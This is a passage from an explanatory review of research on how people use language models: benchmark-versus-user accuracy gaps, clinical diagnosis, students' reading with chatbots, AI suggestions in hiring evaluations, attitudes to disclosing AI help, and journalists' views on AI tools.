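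In only 34% of the conversations, the user entered the question almost word for word and accepted the model's answer, the pattern assumed in benchmark testing. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that users got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or left out a detail needed to solve a mathematics problem. Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the weaker model's performance dropped less when people used it.

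*ChatBench* suggests that part of the gap comes from the way benchmarks test models. Many require the model to reply with a single letter. Scores from that method differed from users' results by 21 points on average, but the difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely. According to Chang and colleagues, HALIE's quiz also required single-letter replies when it tested models alone, so some of HALIE's reversals may reflect an unrealistic test of the model rather than anything that users did. The remaining gap is still large, but it was measured with crowd workers answering questions that someone else had chosen.

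Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, found a similar pattern in a task closer to office work. They asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had an assistant that searched the manual and answered with a small, medium or large Llama model. With all three sizes, people did better than the assistant alone when it was given each question once, and their satisfaction hardly depended on the model's size. People could also read the manual themselves, so their results do not reflect only the assistant's help.

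In medicine, a strong model often does better alone than when a doctor uses it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why, but the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

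In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues redesigned the system in response to that result. Clinicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own diagnosis and could explain where it agreed and disagreed with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the results section (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly higher.

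With the full case pasted in, the model no longer depended on what a doctor chose to mention, which removed one likely source of failure. In HALIE's terms, Everett and colleagues changed the system logic. This supports HALIE's distinction between model and system more directly than HALIE's own experiments do, because those experiments kept the system fixed.

Two more medical studies found that AI helped. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, doctors with AI scored 33.6, almost the same as AI alone (33.8) and well above doctors alone (29.0), though the study used only five cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of students' top diagnoses were correct with a model's help, compared with 32.4% without it.

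The evidence gives little support to the guess in the HALIE paper. Chat models have not closed the gap, though its form has changed. HALIE's most striking cases were weak models that did unexpectedly well with users. Since then, studies have more often found that strong models lose some of their advantage when people use them. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models are old by now, and newer models may be better at asking for whatever a user has left out.

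Repeating these experiments for every new model would be expensive. HALIE suggested using language models to simulate users, but said researchers must test with real people at least once to know what to imitate. *ChatBench* supports this. A simulator with no special training overestimated how well people would do because it did not make their mistakes. After training on real conversations, its correlation with people's actual accuracy rose from about 0.4 to 0.64.

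### Preferences and lasting effects

Discussing the dialogue experiment in *On the subjectivity of human-language model interactions*, Lee said that if the latest version of GPT gave only safe and conservative answers, users might prefer an older version whose answers were more varied and specific. "People's preferences matter," she added. The crossword results show that people can also like a model that does little to improve their accuracy, so HALIE's case for measuring both preference and accuracy is stronger than the case for measuring either alone.

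None of these measures covers what happens after the session ends. Lee and her co-authors expected that using language models could change how people write and what they believe, even when they aren't using one. They cited an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the views people expressed in their text and in a survey. In the 2023 interview, Lee said researchers did not yet fully understand the long-term effects. She hoped that what she learned about them would influence how developers build and evaluate models.

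## Experiments on reading, hiring and disclosure since 2023

CoAuthor and HALIE recorded what people did while using a language model. Since 2023, Lee has paid more attention to how models affect how much people remember of a text, how they judge someone they have written about, and whether they think readers should know that AI was involved. Two joint papers from 2024 set out the wider questions behind these experiments.

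*A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, with Lee as first author, catalogues the choices involved in building or studying these tools. According to the University of Chicago's *Writing, Reading, and Thinking in the Age of AI*, 36 researchers from 27 institutions analysed 115 papers. They sorted the features into 143 codes, or labels, under 35 dimensions and five aspects: task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem. In CoAuthor, for example, the task is writing a story or essay, the user is a crowd worker, the technology is GPT-3, and the interaction is pressing the tab key for suggestions. The ecosystem is the setting around the tool, including rules and social expectations about AI. Lee's later work on disclosure is largely about this setting, which CoAuthor did not address.

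*Building Machines That Learn and Think with People* (2024), by Katherine Collins, Lee and others, argues that AI could become a "thought partner" instead of a passive tool. Lee gave its three requirements in a University of Chicago news article: the model should understand us, we should understand the model, and both should share an understanding of the world. The paper proposes Bayesian methods, in which a system starts with a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose a writing assistant has to guess whether a writer is polishing a draft or still brainstorming:

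$$\frac{P(\text{polishing} \mid \text{edit})}{P(\text{brainstorming} \mid \text{edit})} = \frac{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{polishing})}{P(\text{edit} \mid \text{brainstorming})} \times \frac{P(\text{polishing})}{P(\text{brainstorming})}$$

If the two are equally likely at first, and the writer makes an edit that is four times as common in polishing, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of polishing. The assistant should then suggest better words rather than plot twists. This is a proposal, and no experiment has shown that such a partner would help. Lee added in the article that AI must augment thinking "without diminishing our capacity for creativity and critical thinking".

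### Reading with a chatbot

While still at Microsoft Research, Lee worked with colleagues there and at Cambridge University Press & Assessment to study how chatbots affect learning. She is the fourth of twelve authors on the resulting paper, *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig et al., 2025). The team recruited 405 students aged 14 and 15 from seven schools in England and analysed the results of 344.

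Each student studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for one passage. For the other, 184 students took notes without the chatbot, and 160 took notes with it available. The researchers assigned students to these groups at random and tested them three days later without warning.

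| Test (maximum score) | Chatbot, group 1 | Notes, group 1 | Effect | Chatbot, group 2 | Chatbot and notes, group 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention of facts (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 | 8.95 | 9.68 | 0.13 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 |

The effect is the average difference from using the chatbot alone, divided by the standard deviation of the students' individual differences. Students did better on all three tests with notes alone than with the chatbot alone. Adding notes to the chatbot produced small, barely significant gains in retention and comprehension (p = 0.040 and 0.048) and no gain in free recall.

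Copying may explain why combining note-taking with the chatbot helped so little. About a quarter of the students who had both took notes in which more than 70% of the three-word sequences also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students could question the chatbot first and then take notes without it, or that the software could block pasting.

The students' impressions did not match their scores. They enjoyed the chatbot more than taking notes and rated it more helpful. In one group, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, although the paper's abstract says that most students preferred the chatbot. In the other group, half preferred combining the chatbot with notes and 16% preferred the chatbot alone.

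The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it cannot show that the chatbot harmed learning. Using it may have been better than plain reading but worse than taking notes. About half the students often or always took notes when they studied, while only about 15% used a chatbot that often, so practice may account for part of the difference. In nearly half of the 4,929 prompts, students asked for background or fuller explanations, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. The tests covered only the passages, so they would not measure anything students learned that way. Students questioned whether the chatbot could be trusted in only six prompts.

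Lee's group has since reported other trade-offs in two CHI 2026 papers, which the University of Chicago page summarises. In one, AI helped people analyse poems and narrowed the gap between novices and experts, but it made the experience better for novices and worse for experts. Readers who relied heavily on AI did better but enjoyed the task less, though people who were already enjoying it less may have asked for more help.

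The other paper varied when people could use AI while writing an argument based on several documents. Having AI from the start improved performance when time was short but lowered it when there was plenty of time. Starting without AI had the opposite effects. With enough time, it may therefore be better to think first and consult AI later. Kreijkes and colleagues propose the reverse order for schools, but the tasks differ enough that researchers would have to test both orders with students.

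### Jennifer, John and autocomplete

In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), which won the CHI 2026 award, Lee and two psychologists used CoAuthor's editor to influence what people wrote. They asked 672 people in the United States to assess two applicants for a junior financial analyst job. "Jennifer" and "John" had equally strong résumés, with the same degree and grades, but different hobbies (yoga and pilates for her, a soccer league for him).

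The evaluators read both résumés and then wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory. They had to press the tab key at least eight times, each time to request short phrases from GPT-4o, but did not have to use any. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator one of three kinds of suggestion for Jennifer: competence ("confident in financial analysis"), warmth ("makes others feel included") or neutral ("organized and responsible"). Suggestions for John were always neutral. Evaluators accepted 73% of the suggestions for Jennifer, and the accepted phrases made up 39% of the words in her evaluations.

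Afterwards, the evaluators rated the candidates, chose one to hire and proposed a salary for each. Each group had a little over 220 evaluators.

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Her average salary | John's average salary | Gap | Chose to hire her | Evaluators who would enjoy working with her more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 | 41.5% | 149 |
| Warmth | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 | 39.7% | 158 |
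| Competence | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 | 44.6% | 126 |

The salary gap was statistically significant with neutral suggestions (p = 0.002) and warmth suggestions (p = 0.025), but not with competence suggestions (p = 0.278). The gap was about 0.21, 0.15 and 0.07 standard deviations of the difference between the two offers, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that the competence phrases eliminated the gap.

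This goes further than the evidence allows. The paper's main text reports tests for a gap within each group but not for whether the gap differed between groups. The gap was $628 smaller with competence suggestions than with neutral ones. A rough calculation from the published figures gives that difference a standard error of about $450 and a p-value of about 0.16, so it could easily be chance. Half of the narrowing came from a $314 drop in offers to John, and offers to Jennifer rose by the same amount.

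The effects on hiring and leadership were similarly uncertain. Evaluators in every group still chose John for the job more often than Jennifer, and the groups' choices did not differ significantly (p = 0.488). More evaluators chose Jennifer to lead a difficult project after seeing competence phrases than after seeing warmth phrases (98 versus 75), but there was no reliable difference from the neutral group.

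There is better evidence that the competence phrases made Jennifer seem less likeable. They lowered her warmth rating by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale that compared her with John, and fewer evaluators thought they would enjoy working with her more than with him. She was still the more popular colleague in all three groups. Liu and colleagues suggest the drop could be backlash, the dislike women sometimes face when they appear assertive, but say they cannot establish the cause from their data.

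A simpler explanation is that evaluators may have believed what they had just written. The assistant matched its phrases to the tone of the sentence, so it needed criticisms as well as praise. The criticisms in the competence group included "less approachable in group settings" and "less attuned to others' needs", so the tool sometimes described Jennifer as cold. A version that paired the competence phrases with criticisms unrelated to warmth could separate the two explanations.

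The same mechanism could also bias evaluators. In the warmth group, evaluators used more words about warmth and slightly fewer about competence, and they rated Jennifer's technical skill 0.28 points lower than the neutral group did. The suggestions did not widen the salary gap or significantly change who got the job. Bias is still a practical concern, because models can produce such wording without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues cite research in which language models attributed less agency to women and wrote weaker reference letters for them. Most of their participants did not realise that the suggestions were meant to influence them, so an employer could not count on evaluators to notice.

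Liu and colleagues recommend that employers tell evaluators what the tool does and let them opt in, and they suggest showing neutral phrases alongside the others. They also ask who should decide which stereotypes a tool counters. Every group in their experiment had an assistant, so it cannot show whether writing with AI reduces bias compared with writing without it. No group saw competence phrases for John, so the results cannot separate a correction for gender from a boost that any favoured candidate would get. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they assessed candidates for only one kind of job.

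### Who should disclose, and what it costs

An employer reading such an evaluation may want to know that AI helped write it. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) studied when people think writers should disclose such help.

In August 2025, 727 people in the United States each read one short scenario and answered yes or no to whether AI disclosure was necessary. The scenario put them in the position of either the reader or the writer, chosen at random. It also varied the purpose of the text and four features of how the writer had used AI:

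- **Replaceability**: whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI.
- **Effort**: how much work the writer had put in.
- **Intentionality**: whether the writer had steered the AI towards a clear goal or let it lead.
- **Directness**: whether the AI's words went into the text with little editing.

People in the writer's position had 79.7% lower odds of judging disclosure necessary than people in the reader's position. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so this does not mean that 80% fewer writers said yes. If 80% of readers thought disclosure necessary, their odds would be 4 to 1 and the writers' odds would be about 0.8 to 1, meaning roughly 45% of writers thought it necessary.

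The figure also applies to a particular case. Fang and colleagues used a logistic regression that let the effect of each feature differ between readers and writers. In a model of that kind, the coefficient for writers (−1.593) describes scenarios in which all four features are low. When the writer has steered the AI deliberately and the other three stay low, the model adds 1.547:

$$e^{-1.593} \approx 0.20 \qquad\qquad e^{-1.593 + 1.547} \approx 0.96$$

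The writers' odds are then only about 4% lower than the readers'. The same coefficients put the writers' odds at about half the readers' when averaged over high and low levels of all four features. The paper and a University of Chicago news article both give the 80% figure without this qualification.

Deliberate steering closed the gap mainly by cutting readers' odds of wanting disclosure by about 71%. The paper reports that steering also made writers more likely to think disclosure necessary, but that increase was small, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests it could be due to chance.

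Readers were also more likely to want disclosure when the AI's words went directly into the text, which multiplied the odds by about 2.6, and when the writer could not have written the text without AI. Neither effect differed significantly between readers and writers. The text's purpose (evaluation, learning or entertainment) made no significant difference.

Effort had no clear effect either, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to excuse writers who had worked hard. But the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with high effort cutting readers' odds by nearly half or raising them by about 60%, so effort may still matter. Participants were also judging an imagined situation, and they might act differently with their own work.

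Writers may have reason to hesitate if readers think less of AI-assisted work. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong, Guo, Lee and seven colleagues measured that penalty by showing 1,970 people the same human-written health news article. Some versions carried a note saying that AI tools had assisted, and the author's photo, name and biography varied to suggest different races and genders. Because the text never changed, any difference in ratings came from the note or the author details.

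The note lowered ratings significantly (p = 0.021), but by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Cheong and colleagues found no significant evidence that people penalised some groups of authors more than others. About a fifth of participants did not correctly recall whether there had been a note, so the penalty may be somewhat larger among readers who notice one.

The researchers also had two models rate the article, because employers and publishers increasingly use AI to screen writing. With the note present, GPT-4o-mini's scores were 0.11 points lower and Qwen2.5-7B's were 0.13 points lower. Unlike the human raters' scores, their scores also varied with the author's identity. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini scored Black authors higher than Asian authors, and Qwen scored women higher than men. These gaps largely disappeared when the note was present, so disclosing AI use lowered the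 favoured authors' scores the most.

The penalty for disclosing AI use therefore seems small when a single reader judges a news article. It could matter more where small differences decide who gets a job or a place, but the experiment did not involve such a decision, and it used only one article and one vaguely worded note. It also cannot explain the gap between readers and writers in the survey. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may give themselves too much credit for work done with AI, but neither study tested whether this explains the gap better than fear of a penalty does.

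### What journalists would hand over

For people who write for a living, choosing what to give to AI also affects the skills and relationships their work depends on. Nishal, Lee and colleagues interviewed 20 science journalists about this for *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* (2026). Lee, the second of four authors, did the work while at Microsoft Research. The interviews dealt with pitches, the short proposals freelancers send to editors in the hope of a commission. A pitch has a fixed form but needs an original angle, and it often has to win over an editor who doesn't know the writer.

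The researchers showed each journalist four imaginary tools. These differed in whether the tool or the writer acted first, how much the writer could configure the tool, and whether it gathered information, proposed ideas, wrote drafts or gave feedback. The journalists welcomed help with finding information and with feedback, as long as they decided what to use. They were much more reluctant to let AI come up with the main idea or write a draft. Many linked that work to their independence, skills and job satisfaction.

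The journalists also objected to some uses that look routine. They felt that a tool that adjusts a writer's voice would take away a chance to reflect on what they were saying. They had a similar concern about AI first drafts, because they often work out what a story is about and why it matters by writing the draft themselves. Some would accept an AI draft for a quick or routine story when money was tight.

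Nishal and colleagues distinguish between control over a task and how doing the task shapes a person's professional identity. Looking for someone to interview is a chore that a tool could take over, but it also teaches a journalist to judge sources. A writer could therefore approve every suggestion and still lose a skill over time.

The journalists wanted to keep the planning stage for themselves, which fits the story-writing experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues, where adding a person helped most at that stage. The interviews are weaker evidence on the loss of skills, because they record what 20 freelancers expected from tools that did not exist, and the school experiment showed how wrong people can be about what helps them. Pitches are also a special case, since a journalist might guard a published story more closely. Nishal and colleagues say that short studies are poorly suited to detecting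 changes in professional identity and call for research that follows people for longer.
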